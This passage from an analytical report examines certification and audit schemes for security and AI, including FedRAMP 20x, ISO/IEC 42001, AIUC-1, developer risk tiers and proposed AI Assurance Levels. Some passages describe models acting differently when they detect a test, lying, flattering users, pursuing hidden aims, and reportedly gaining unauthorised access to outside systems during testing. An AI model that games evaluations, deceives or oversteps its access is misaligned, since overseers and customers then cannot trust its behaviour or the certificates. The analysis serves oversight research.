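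This may well be true, but it makes the certificate very hard to refute. The standard contains more than 200 requirements. Suppose a conscientious company meets each of them on 99 percent of days, independently of the others. It would meet all 200 on only 13 percent of days, so a skilled investigator who arrives after a breach will usually find a lapse. Investigators would find one just as often if the standard did nothing to prevent breaches.

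A fair test of whether compliance prevents breaches would apply the same forensic examination to certified companies with and without breaches. Verizon, which assesses companies against the payment card security standard (PCI DSS), came close in 2015 when it reported that fewer than a third were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. If about 70 percent of ordinary certified companies have lapsed and all of the breached ones have, a lapse is only about 1.4 times as common among the breached, which would be weak evidence that compliance protects anyone.

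A bank or customer relies on the certificate until the next assessment, so a certificate that stops being true after a few months does not serve its purpose, even if the assessor made no mistake.

### Four causes and their remedies

These gaps have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | What a second check would find | Remedy | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
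| Fraud | The claim was false on the day | Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | A randomised experiment |
| Narrow scope | The claim was true only of the part examined | A public statement of what the assessor covered | Weak |
| Decay after the visit | The claim was true but no longer is | Expiry dates and more frequent checks | Some, mostly about when firms seek assessment |
| A requirement that misses the risk | The firm meets every requirement and is still exposed | Measure the harm, or something close to it | Good for restaurants, thin for security |

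It is often hard to tell fraud from an honest mistake. A small supplier may misread a technical requirement and award itself the points in good faith. Prosecutors have to prove that the company knew the truth or recklessly ignored it, but a back-check corrects the score whether or not the error was honest.

Back-checks should also work better on assessors than on suppliers, because assessors take the same risk many times. Suppose the government re-examined a random 5 percent of the certificates issued by private firms. A supplier with a false certificate would have a 95 percent chance of escaping re-examination. An assessor that had wrongly passed 50 suppliers would have an 8 percent chance that none of those certificates was re-examined. The department already employs people who could do this work. The experiment doesn't guarantee that they would succeed, however, because a second engineer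 can repeat a smoke reading more easily than a judgement about whether a firm's incident plan is adequate.

A narrow scope can be legitimate. A supplier may move its sensitive files to a small, well-protected network and leave everything else out of the assessment, which is good security if the files stay there. The buyer needs to know what the assessment covered. Disclosing the scope didn't stop CMMI's appraised units from shrinking, so disclosure seems to help careful buyers more than it changes how suppliers behave.

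Practices can decay after a firm is certified. CMMI's expiry rule brought firms back for new appraisals but didn't show whether their work had improved. Under CMMC, a senior person affirms every year that the supplier still complies, which makes a false claim easier to prosecute but adds no new evidence of compliance. Automated checks could find a lapse within hours, but only in safeguards that software can monitor.

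Target's breach illustrates the last cause as well as decay. The card standard recommended, but did not require, separating card systems from the rest of a company's network. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still leave attackers a path from a contractor's login to the tills, which more honest assessors wouldn't have closed. The restaurant grades in Los Angeles worked partly because inspectors checked the kitchen hygiene that affects whether diners get ill. The closest equivalent in security is to hire people to attempt a break-in, but a failed attempt shows only that those attackers didn't find a way in.

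## FedRAMP and the move from documents to automated checks

FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, now wants software to check a provider's safeguards continually, not only when an assessor visits. It will accept new applications under Rev5, its older, document-based process, until 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

### Approval by document

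The White House budget office set up FedRAMP in 2011. GAO's *Federal Authorization Program Usage Increasing, but Challenges Need to Be Fully Addressed* (2024) describes the usual route to approval, in which the provider first rates its service as low, moderate or high impact. Higher ratings require more controls. In April 2023, 76 percent of the approvals that major agencies relied on were at the moderate level and 17 percent at the high level.

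The provider then writes a security plan that explains in prose how it meets each control, and there can be several hundred controls. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) gives the length of such a plan as 800 to more than 1,000 pages. An accredited assessor, whom the provider chooses and pays, tests the controls and writes a report, and the provider lists the weaknesses it still has to fix. An agency that wants the service sponsors it by reviewing all this material and formally accepting the risk. FedRAMP's office does a final review before it lists the service as approved.

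Other agencies can then reuse the same file. In April 2023, FedRAMP had 300 approved services and 1,478 agency approvals based on them, or about five per service. A draft of the current rules, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), forbids agencies to add their own security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. After approval, the provider sends monthly updates and the assessor returns every year.

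### Cost, delay and quality

Eight providers told GAO that approval had cost them an estimated $300,000 to $3.7 million, with an average of about $1.6 million. The figures are hard to compare because one provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small firm's $3 million also included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. Most sponsoring agencies spent between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. An agency that waits for another to sponsor a service avoids most of that expense, which may help explain why providers had trouble finding sponsors.

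Reviews were also slow. One provider told GAO it had waited several months for any reply about the status of its application. FedRAMP (2025) reports that 25 packages were in its review queue in April 2025, the fewest since July 2022.

Slow approval didn't stop agencies from using cloud services. In the survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of 24 agencies said they used services that FedRAMP hadn't approved, and one of them used 90. An official at one agency said a provider was taking so long to get through FedRAMP's process that the agency had issued its own approval in the meantime.

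GAO also examined the agencies' files for ten systems that relied on approved cloud services. Only three files summarised the results of all the control tests that GAO looked for. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, had left out the results for 17 controls on one of its own systems. The next agency to read such a file couldn't tell whether the safeguards were missing or only the paperwork. Eleven agencies said FedRAMP had made their data more secure, 10 saw no change and one thought its data had become less secure.

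The monthly updates came as copy-protected PDFs and spreadsheets, which agencies couldn't load into their own security software. Staff had to open and read each file, and often they didn't. In a small sample for GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), agencies fully monitored only three of eight cloud systems.

### The approval of GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The Justice Department reviewed it, approved it and began using it in 2020, and FedRAMP received the product's application that April. ProPublica reconstructed the next five years from internal records and interviews.

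FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft's GCC High encrypts data as it moves between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but never got the detail they wanted, even for email alone. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and restarted it the following summer with a new team. That team reviewed only two of the product's many services, found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, mainly because several agencies already depended on it, and warned of unknown risks in the cover report.

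Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation". John Bergin, its liaison with FedRAMP, says the diagrams always fell short because FedRAMP had no standard for them. Former reviewers reply that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail. The reviewers' main complaint was about what they couldn't see, so the case doesn't establish that GCC High was insecure. It does show that FedRAMP had lost the power to refuse, because agencies could adopt a service during the review and each adoption made a refusal more disruptive.

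A former reviewer also told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors hired by Microsoft, had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence, because it knew they might leave them out of a report their client was paying for. Kratos stands by its official recommendation of GCC High and denies that it would ever sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet.

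### Key Security Indicators and the four classes

In March 2025 GSA announced a new path to approval, FedRAMP 20x, which it hoped would cut approval times by up to half. The provider no longer needs a sponsor or a thousand-page plan. It has to show that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, short statements of a security outcome. One is that the provider uses automation to manage every account's privileges securely. Software collects much of the evidence directly from the provider's systems and puts it in machine-readable files. Teuscher reports that FedRAMP wanted automated checks for at least 80 percent of the requirements.

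FedRAMP had 60 indicators by early 2026 and cut them to 46 in May. The change was smaller than it looks, because ten of the 14 became ordinary rules, three disappeared when FedRAMP merged four indicators on staff training into one, and one, on multi-factor login, became part of another indicator. FedRAMP warns providers in its *Changelog* (2026) that more than 150 other rules also apply.

The Consolidated Rules of June 2026 introduced Classes A to D and made the pilot scheme permanent. FedRAMP publishes the rules as prose and as a data file, but only the data file is authoritative, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The table shows what FedRAMP (2026) asks of providers on the 20x path.

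| Class | Replaces | Automated methods per indicator | History of results | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready" status | Optional | Optional | A recent one from another scheme, such as SOC 2 Type 2 |
| B | Low | At least 1, recommended | Recommended | Required, at most 3 months old |
| C | Moderate | At least 2, required | 6 months, required | Required, at most 3 months old |
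| D | High | At least 4, required | 18 months, required | Required, at most 3 months old |

A new service without six months of results can still enter Class C if it has the means to collect them and agrees to do so, so a buyer can't assume that every Class C certificate is based on six months of data. In Class B, automated checks are recommended but not required. Class D had not yet been piloted in July, when FedRAMP (2026) planned to run a pilot late in the year and open the class to applicants in early 2027.

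Class A makes the quality of SOC 2 audits a federal concern because a provider can enter with a Type 2 report from the past 12 months, and an independent assessment of the rest of its application is optional. FedRAMP requires the complete report, verified documents about the audit engagement, and an explanation of how the provider addresses seven of the indicators. It doesn't accept "see SOC 2 report" as an explanation. These requirements should make it harder to enter just by having a SOC 2 report, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal an auditor who had signed without testing. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to start moving to a higher class.

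### One indicator, from query to published result

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code or a hardware key. Codes are easy to defeat because a fake website can trick a person into typing one in, but hardware keys resist this kind of phishing. myctrl.tools' *Enforcing Phishing-Resistant MFA* records that one indicator in the pilots required phishing-resistant login for all users. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) now calls for secure passwordless methods where feasible, and otherwise for strong passwords with a phishing-resistant second factor.

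Suppose a provider has 1,000 user accounts. It starts with a list of those accounts and every place where people can log in. A script then queries the identity system that handles the logins. myctrl.tools gives sample commands that list the login policies and show whether security keys are switched on. These commands would be a poor check by themselves, since a policy may not cover everyone and using a key may be optional. A thorough script also looks up which login methods each account can use.

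The script compares the answers with the values the provider has set as correct. A sample file from the software vendor Platform28 makes multi-factor login compulsory, requires hardware-key standards, and forbids text messages, emailed codes, app codes and push notifications, even as a fallback. If six of the 1,000 accounts still accept text messages, the check fails and can list those accounts. The provider records the result with the method, frequency and time of the check, and shares it through a "trust center", an online store that FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires it to use. Repeated results build the history that Class C requires.

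This improves on sampling. An assessor who picked 25 of the 1,000 accounts at random would miss all six weak ones about 86 percent of the time, while the script checks every account on the list. Automated checks also keep the evidence more current. If a setting goes wrong at a random moment and stays wrong until someone looks, a yearly visit finds the error after six months on average, while a daily query finds it after 12 hours.

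The result covers only human users. Programs also log in to other programs, often with keys that never expire. Coalfire, writing with the software company Teleport, calls these machine logins the most consistent gap it sees when preparing firms for 20x. A separate indicator covers them, so a provider could have a perfect score for its human users and still leave a permanent key where an attacker could find it.

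### What the pilots showed

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and covered low-impact services. It admitted only services that used mainly cloud-native technology and ran on a cloud FedRAMP had already approved (FedRAMP, 2025). These were probably among the easiest services to check automatically. *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that FedRAMP received 26 complete packages and finished reviewing 13 of them in that time. GAO counts 12 initial approvals. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, told MeriTalk that there had been too many submissions for his staff and that "too many of them were not good enough".

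FedRAMP restricted entry to the second pilot, which covered moderate-impact services. It had planned to finish by mid-December 2025, but a government shutdown delayed the work, and the pilot ran from 18 November to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). It approved the first group, limited to three participants, on 6 March and six more providers by 27 April.

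The programme concluded in its recap of the first pilot that indicators could replace yearly manual assessments while improving security, and in its recap of the second that the approach adapts easily to higher security levels. The office that runs 20x wrote both recaps, and neither compares the faults that the old and new methods found in similar services. The pilots show that automated evidence is workable. Teuscher's firm prepared its submission with one or two full-time engineers, helped by AI tools and its earlier audits. Teuscher had previously worked for a company that sells compliance software, and a firm with less preparation would presumably need more people.

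Submissions in FedRAMP's first pilot ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing". Reviews in the second pilot went faster when the provider had clearly defined what would count as a failure and when the assessor had read the code behind the checks. But assessors weren't sure how deeply they should test. FedRAMP praises letting providers present evidence in their own way as a release from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". SOC 2 gives companies a similar freedom, which makes its reports hard to compare.

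### What a passing check leaves open

A Class C provider needs two automated methods for every indicator, including those on staff training and incident response. It could count how many employees finished a course, or send them a fake phishing email and count how many clicked. Both are automated, but the email tests the risk much more directly. The requirement doesn't specify which methods to use, and course records are easier to collect.

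A second method also helps less if both methods use the same list of accounts. If each method independently misses one lapse in ten, together they would miss only one in a hundred. But if 50 old accounts are not on the list, neither method will find a lapse in any of them, however often it runs. The provider has to compile the list some other way, for instance by searching the network for systems that nobody recorded.

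The provider also writes the check. A careless programmer might write a script that reports a pass whenever the identity system doesn't respond, and a dishonest one could edit the results. In December 2025 prosecutors announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, alleging that she told others to conceal the true state of a cloud platform during demonstrations to assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. A daily check is harder to fake than a demonstration, but the provider still controls the script and the results file. Assessors could instead run their own queries with read-only access, although the provider would still be paying them.

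20x probably wouldn't have settled the argument over GCC High. A query can confirm that a connection is encrypted only if somebody knows the connection exists, and people involved in building Microsoft's cloud services told ProPublica that the company's own engineers had struggled to map these connections. The Justice Department also learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers based in China were helping to maintain the system. Microsoft says it had told Justice officials about its foreign engineers before 2020, but its written security plan didn't mention them. An automated check on login methods would have passed any engineer who used a hardware key, including those in China.

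### The case for and against the faster path

Agencies use unapproved services anyway, so a service that doesn't get a quick review often gets no central review. A cheaper process should bring more of those services into the scheme, along with small firms that can't spend $3 million on approval. FedRAMP acknowledges that Rev5 typically also requires a provider to build a separate government version of its product. When a service doesn't need a sponsor, FedRAMP can make its decision before any agency depends on the service. Justice had sponsored GCC High and was already using it when its chief information officer sided with Microsoft against FedRAMP's reviewers.

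However, FedRAMP has become much faster while its resources have shrunk. It approved fewer than 350 services in its first ten years, or about three a month. In its April 2025 monthly report, it announced 29 new approvals. The first approval under 20x came three months later, so automated evidence can't explain the increase. Some of it came from clearing a backlog. But the office now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, and people who have worked there told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says that FedRAMP now has stronger oversight, and that its role is to give agencies enough information to make their own risk decisions.

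That division of labour only works if the agencies read the information. In GAO's 2026 sample, the State Department and the Small Business Administration each had a system for which they couldn't show they had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports. With machine-readable files instead of PDFs, an agency's software could raise an alarm when a check fails, but someone at the agency would still have to set up the alarm and respond to it.

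The new path is better for safeguards that software can read, and that alone makes it worth adopting. For questions like the ones about GCC High's data flows, it will help only if FedRAMP uses the time saved to have qualified people study how a system is built. FedRAMP may not do this, because it has few staff and is under pressure to approve services quickly. A fair comparison would have the same testers try to break into similar services approved through each path.

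Login settings are nearly ideal for automated checks because the provider and the assessor can agree on the correct value in advance, so nobody has to judge each answer. Reading a setting with a script also doesn't change it. A provider that knows a check runs every hour can pass only by keeping the setting correct all day, which is the indicator's purpose. A language model is much harder to check because most of what it might say has no agreed correct value, and it may behave differently when it detects a test.

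## Maturity models and certificates now offered for AI

Most schemes for AI grade the organisation, which is easier to check than the model. CMMI Institute and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publish maturity models for firms that build or use AI. Firms can also be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how they manage AI. AIUC-1 certifies AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to do tasks with some independence. Anthropic and OpenAI assign risk tiers to their own models.

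| Scheme | What it examines | Highest grade | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMI AI Maturity | How a firm builds, buys and uses AI | Not set out in the published summary | An appraisal team |
| Cloud Security Alliance model | A firm's security programme for AI | Level 5, a fully automated and self-improving programme | Usually the firm itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A firm's system for managing AI | None; a firm passes or fails | An outside certifier |
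| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the controls around it | None; an agent passes or fails | The company that wrote the standard, after an outside audit |
| Developers' risk tiers | A model's dangerous abilities | "Critical" at OpenAI; no fixed top at Anthropic | The developer |

### Grading the organisation

CMMI Institute launched its AI Maturity model in mid-2026 and summarises it in *CMMI AIM* (2026). The model adds material on AI to all 31 of CMMI's practice areas, but only 126 of the 276 practices changed, according to an earlier version of the summary. The model covers eight domains, including data, security, safety and staff, and applies to firms that only buy AI as well as those that build it. Ordinary CMMI appraisals haven't changed, so a supplier's existing Level 5 rating isn't evidence of how well it handles AI.

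The summary doesn't include the top level's requirements. If that level follows the usual CMMI pattern, a firm would have to measure its AI work statistically and keep improving it. The value of doing so depends on what the firm measures. For example, a firm could track how quickly its customer-service chatbot closes complaints, and improve that figure every quarter by making the chatbot better at getting customers to give up.

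IBM Consulting sponsored the working group of more than 25 experts that wrote the AI material, and about 100 companies gave input. ISACA, the professional association that owns CMMI Institute, says IBM Consulting was also one of three organisations evaluated in the pilot. Another was Infosys, whose chief delivery officer says the company contributed to the content and the assessment method.

A pilot on firms that helped to write the model is a weak test of it. Large firms often help to write industry standards, because they have the expertise and can spare the staff. ISACA describes the pilot as validating that assessors can apply the model "reliably and consistently", yet gives no figures for how often they agreed. The much older CMMI pilot did report how often its two teams disagreed.

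Firms may soon have commercial reasons to seek a high AI rating. *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams* (Salivio, 2026) describes the model as a way for European companies to map their duties under the EU AI Act and other digital laws. If customers or regulators begin to ask for a particular level, the pressures that shaped CMMI's earlier ratings will also apply to its AI ratings.

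The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) has five levels and twelve categories, such as incident response, data security and controls on what agents may access. Each category has one to three indicators per level from Level 2 up, or 48 to 144 in total. Level 1 has no indicators because it means the firm has no AI-specific security. A firm gets a separate level for each category, which gives more detail than a single CMMI number.

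Unusually for the publisher of a maturity model, the alliance advises most firms not to aim for Level 5 in most categories, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk only slightly. It considers Level 3 or 4 reasonable for many large firms, and Level 2 or 3 for small ones.

The alliance suggests that firms start with a 30-minute self-assessment, and lets them replace an indicator with one that suits them better. Replacing indicators is harmless while a firm uses the model to plan its own spending, but it would make Level 3 easy to claim if a large customer started to demand it. The alliance also states that the model does not show whether any particular AI project is secure.

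ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, has no levels. To earn the certificate, a firm needs an AI policy, people responsible for it, competent staff, assessments of risk and of the effects on people, internal audits and regular management reviews. The firm decides how much risk it will accept. The certifier checks that this management system exists and that the firm follows it.

ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger outside supervision than the other schemes. An accreditation body can examine the certifier, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, has set requirements for certifiers since July 2025 (iTeh Standards, 2025). ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that ANAB accredited in May 2025. The firm seeking the certificate still chooses and pays its certifier.

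### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

Fortune (2025) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. It combines certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), lists the requirements of AIUC's standard as of 15 July 2026. The 51 requirements in force cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. For example, a company must keep each customer's data separate from other customers' data and have a plan for when an AI agent's false statements cost a customer a lot of money.

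Six of the 51 require outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. The experts try to manipulate the agent and look for harmful answers, out-of-scope answers, made-up facts, unsafe tool use, and any other risks the company has identified. The rest mostly concern safeguards and documents.

In a hypothetical example from AIUC, a company with an agent that handles refunds shows that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that it has a transaction limit, and that each payment is logged. Testers then try to get an unauthorised refund from the agent. The report records what counted as a pass, what went wrong, and whether the fixes worked when retested. This evidence bears much more directly on the risk a customer faces than a certificate for the company's management system does.

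AIUC also recommends judging agents by records of their actions rather than by the reasoning they display, since that reasoning may not match the steps the model used. This is good advice for any assessor, who can also check those records against other evidence, such as a bank's record of a payment.

#### From preparation to certificate

According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC first helps the client fix any gaps, including those in its policies and technical safeguards. AIUC then runs the technical tests, and an outside auditor examines the evidence. Finally, AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman became the first such auditor in February (Schellman, 2026), and BSI, the British standards body, now offers audits too.

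The accounting firm KPMG earned a certificate in August for an AI agent that interviews its staff to collect their expertise. KPMG (2026) reports that the agent underwent more than 900 technical tests. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She added that the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

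The number of tests gives some idea of how much risk could remain. Suppose a serious fault appears in one conversation in 1,000. If the tests were like ordinary conversations and independent of one another, a set of 900 tests would have about a 41 percent chance of missing the fault. An agent that holds 10,000 conversations would show it about ten times. Testers who deliberately provoke the agent should do better, but only for faults they think to look for.

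Agents also change between tests. If a company swaps the underlying model at a random moment, the next outside test is six weeks away on average. AIUC-1 partly covers this gap by requiring the company to test significant changes itself and have a named person approve them.

#### What the certificate can leave out

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. The vendor therefore decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. A buyer has to check that the certificate covers the agent, tools and model version it plans to use.

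Some requirements are optional, including a way for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent. Human approval for sensitive actions is also a supplementary control. Yet AIUC's filing recommends that financial firms make sure staff can pause an agent, and test that this works. Plans for handling failures are mandatory, and the standard gives the ability to freeze the system as an example of what they can include. Many certified companies can therefore probably pause their agents, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it, so a buyer should still ask.

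AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, whereas an outside accreditation body examines ISO certifiers. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article about a White House agreement on AI, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question also applies to her own firm's work on AIUC-1.

A partnership with the AICPA may give the certificate more authority. Bramwell reports that the two organisations announced a joint offering in October 2026 and described it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). They complement each other well because SOC 2 covers a company's general controls and AIUC-1 covers its agent. But the combination would inherit the weaknesses of SOC 2 unless the accountants test more deeply. Buyers may also find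 the name confusing, because the AICPA insists that a SOC 2 report is not a certification but now jointly offers an "assurance certification".

### Whether insurance keeps the certifier honest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the issuer-paid credit ratings that became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps clients prepare for the tests it runs, so a failure could reflect badly on its own advice.

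AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related case for compulsory liability insurance. It argues that a verifier chosen and paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient, while an insurer stakes its own capital on its risk assessment.

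The argument depends on how much of the loss the certifier bears. Suppose a careless agent has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, and AIUC would earn $30,000 from certifying and insuring it. The expected cost of the claim is $50,000, so if AIUC pays all of it, AIUC loses $20,000 on average by certifying the agent. If other insurers pay 90 percent, AIUC's expected cost is $5,000, and it gains $25,000 on average.

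Traditional insurers back AIUC's first policy, which covers the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). If those insurers carry most of the risk, AIUC has less incentive to test rigorously, but the insurers have good reason to check its tests and more power than a single customer to demand changes.

Insurance also directs attention to losses that lead to claims. The ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from made-up answers. An insurer would have little reason to worry about a chatbot that flatters lonely users into spending more time with it, since few of them would ever file a claim. In a disaster, the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, even if the damage costs a hundred times as much.

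An insurer can also reasonably accept a risky client and charge it more, but a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which agents were expensive to insure. Publishing the premium per dollar of cover would give buyers a risk grade from an insurer with money at stake, although companies might object to disclosing their premiums.

The insurance link is better than no counterweight, but it would be more convincing if AIUC paid another laboratory to retest a random sample of certified agents, as in the Gujarat back-checks, and published how often the results differed. In its filing, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

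### Risk tiers that developers set for themselves

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, basing them on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company first names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as significantly helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Staff then test new models for it. If a model has the ability, or the tests can't rule it out, the company applies stronger safeguards.

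Level 3 safeguards include tighter protection against theft of the model and filters that block help with such weapons. Anthropic first used them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Waiting for proof would have been cheaper, so the decision is some evidence that the policy affected what the company did.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in a similar way. In the April 2025 version, a model rates High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company or if it is stolen.

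These tiers rank potential harm, as the impact levels for US federal systems do. A model at AI Safety Level 3 is more dangerous than one at Level 2 and has stronger protection around it. Because of the name, people may easily misread a higher level as a higher score for safety.

The developer chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an internal official responsible for the policy made the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of safety staff made recommendations, management decided, and a board committee oversaw the process. In conformity assessment terms, the result is a first-party declaration, even when outside experts help with the tests.

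#### How the rules have changed

OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the Low and Medium ratings. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly disclosed the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its original policy had committed it to pause training or delay release if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on, the rivals would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. It also argued that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

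The argument about rivals is serious, since a pause by one of several close competitors might gain little time, and that company would lose its influence. The difficulty with thresholds is also real. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer. If a developer can drop the rule under competitive pressure, outsiders can't rely on it much.

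SOC 2 has a mild version of this problem, since managers can rewrite their own controls, but an outside accountant at least has to judge whether the new ones are enough. A developer's board can judge changes to risk tiers, but its members are also responsible for the company's commercial success. A law could make the tiers binding, or an outside body could set the thresholds.

### How a firm could comply while its model misbehaves

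| Scheme | One thing it calls for | How a firm could comply while its model behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| CMMI AI Maturity | Manage data, from where it came from to its quality | Trace every training document, then train a model that flatters its users |
| Cloud Security Alliance model | Keep a registry of approved models | Approve a model that lies, and make sure nobody replaces it with another |
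| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess how an AI system could affect people | Record that the model sometimes gives dangerous advice, and accept the risk |
| AIUC-1 | Document guardrails against catastrophic misuse | File the model developer's own test results |
| Developers' risk tiers | Protect a model that has dangerous abilities | Guard the model well while it pursues hidden aims |

The requirements are still useful, though they don't show what a model tends to do. A registry of approved models stops an employee from quietly installing an unsafe one, and good data records help trace a fault.

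The AIUC-1 example is a little unfair, because it picks a requirement that relies on paperwork. The standard separately classes deception, bias and high-risk advice as harmful outputs, and outside testers look for them every three months. An agent that often lies should fail, but one that lies only in rare situations, or that recognises the test and behaves better during it, could pass.

Most companies that sell agents don't train the underlying model, so the model developer's test results may be their best evidence of whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon. AIUC's auditor can confirm that those results are in the file. But AIUC-1 does not require anyone to repeat the tests, so whoever relies on the certificate is then relying on the developer's own testing.

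Two disclosures in July 2026 show a limit of the developers' tiers. According to CFO Dive, Anthropic revealed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems from a testing environment, and OpenAI revealed that its models were behind a cyber incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. Both companies already had risk tiers, but safeguards against theft and misuse by outsiders do little to stop a model that breaks into another company's systems while carrying out a task its own developer gave it.

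### Evidence of results

No published study appears to show that any of these schemes reduces harm from AI. CMMI's AI model had been in use for only a few months by December 2026. In an executive summary, an unnamed pilot representative predicts that the model will improve companies' "top and bottom lines". The Cloud Security Alliance chose its indicators using expert judgement and explains the reasoning behind each, but those explanations don't show whether firms at Level 4 have fewer incidents than firms at Level 2.

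KPMG's 900 tests show how its agent behaved under examination, but not whether certified agents cause less trouble in use than uncertified ones. The absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence about whether the developers' tiers work, because catastrophes should be rare even without safeguards.

AIUC could be the first to produce useful data, since an insurer learns about losses when clients claim. If 10 percent of uncertified agents had a serious incident each year and certification cut this to 5 percent, researchers comparing certified and uncertified agents would need about 430 in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for the fact that careful companies are probably the first to seek certificates. A fairer test would certify a random half of the companies that applied a year before the rest, and count incidents in both groups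 during that year.

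## Proposals to grade AI audits, and what a grade should count for

Most AI certificates don't show buyers how thorough the assessment was, so a three-week review and a year-long investigation could lead to the same certificate. Some researchers therefore want to grade the audit itself, as accountants and computer-security evaluators already do.

### Precedents in accounting and computer security

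Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. To give reasonable assurance, as in an ordinary financial audit, an accountant gathers enough evidence to state a direct opinion, for example that the accounts are fair. Limited assurance takes much less work, mostly asking questions and looking for odd figures. The accountant then reports only that nothing they found suggested the accounts are wrong. Someone who had barely looked could honestly write the same sentence, so the reader needs to know how much work the accountant did.

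The Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). At EAL1, an evaluator tests whether the security functions work as described. At EAL4, the evaluator also studies the design and at least some of the source code, and at EAL7, the evidence includes mathematical proofs about the design.

A higher assurance level means a deeper check of a stated claim, but the claim can be modest. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned EAL4 in 2002 against requirements written for well-managed computers with non-hostile users. The evaluation was fairly thorough, but it provided little evidence that the system could resist a determined attacker on the internet.

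The countries that accept each other's Common Criteria certificates now put less weight on the levels. They used to recognise evaluations up to EAL4, but since 2014 they have generally stopped at EAL2 unless the evaluator tested the product against requirements the countries had agreed on. Evaluating products against the same requirements can help buyers compare them more than a deeper evaluation of claims each seller wrote.

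### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. That month, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI, a nonprofit to promote outside audits of AI companies (Fortune, 2026). AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI companies' employees, according to The Decoder.

The table gives the paper's requirements, its forecasts of when each level would be feasible, and its cost estimates, which the paper describes as very uncertain.

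| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
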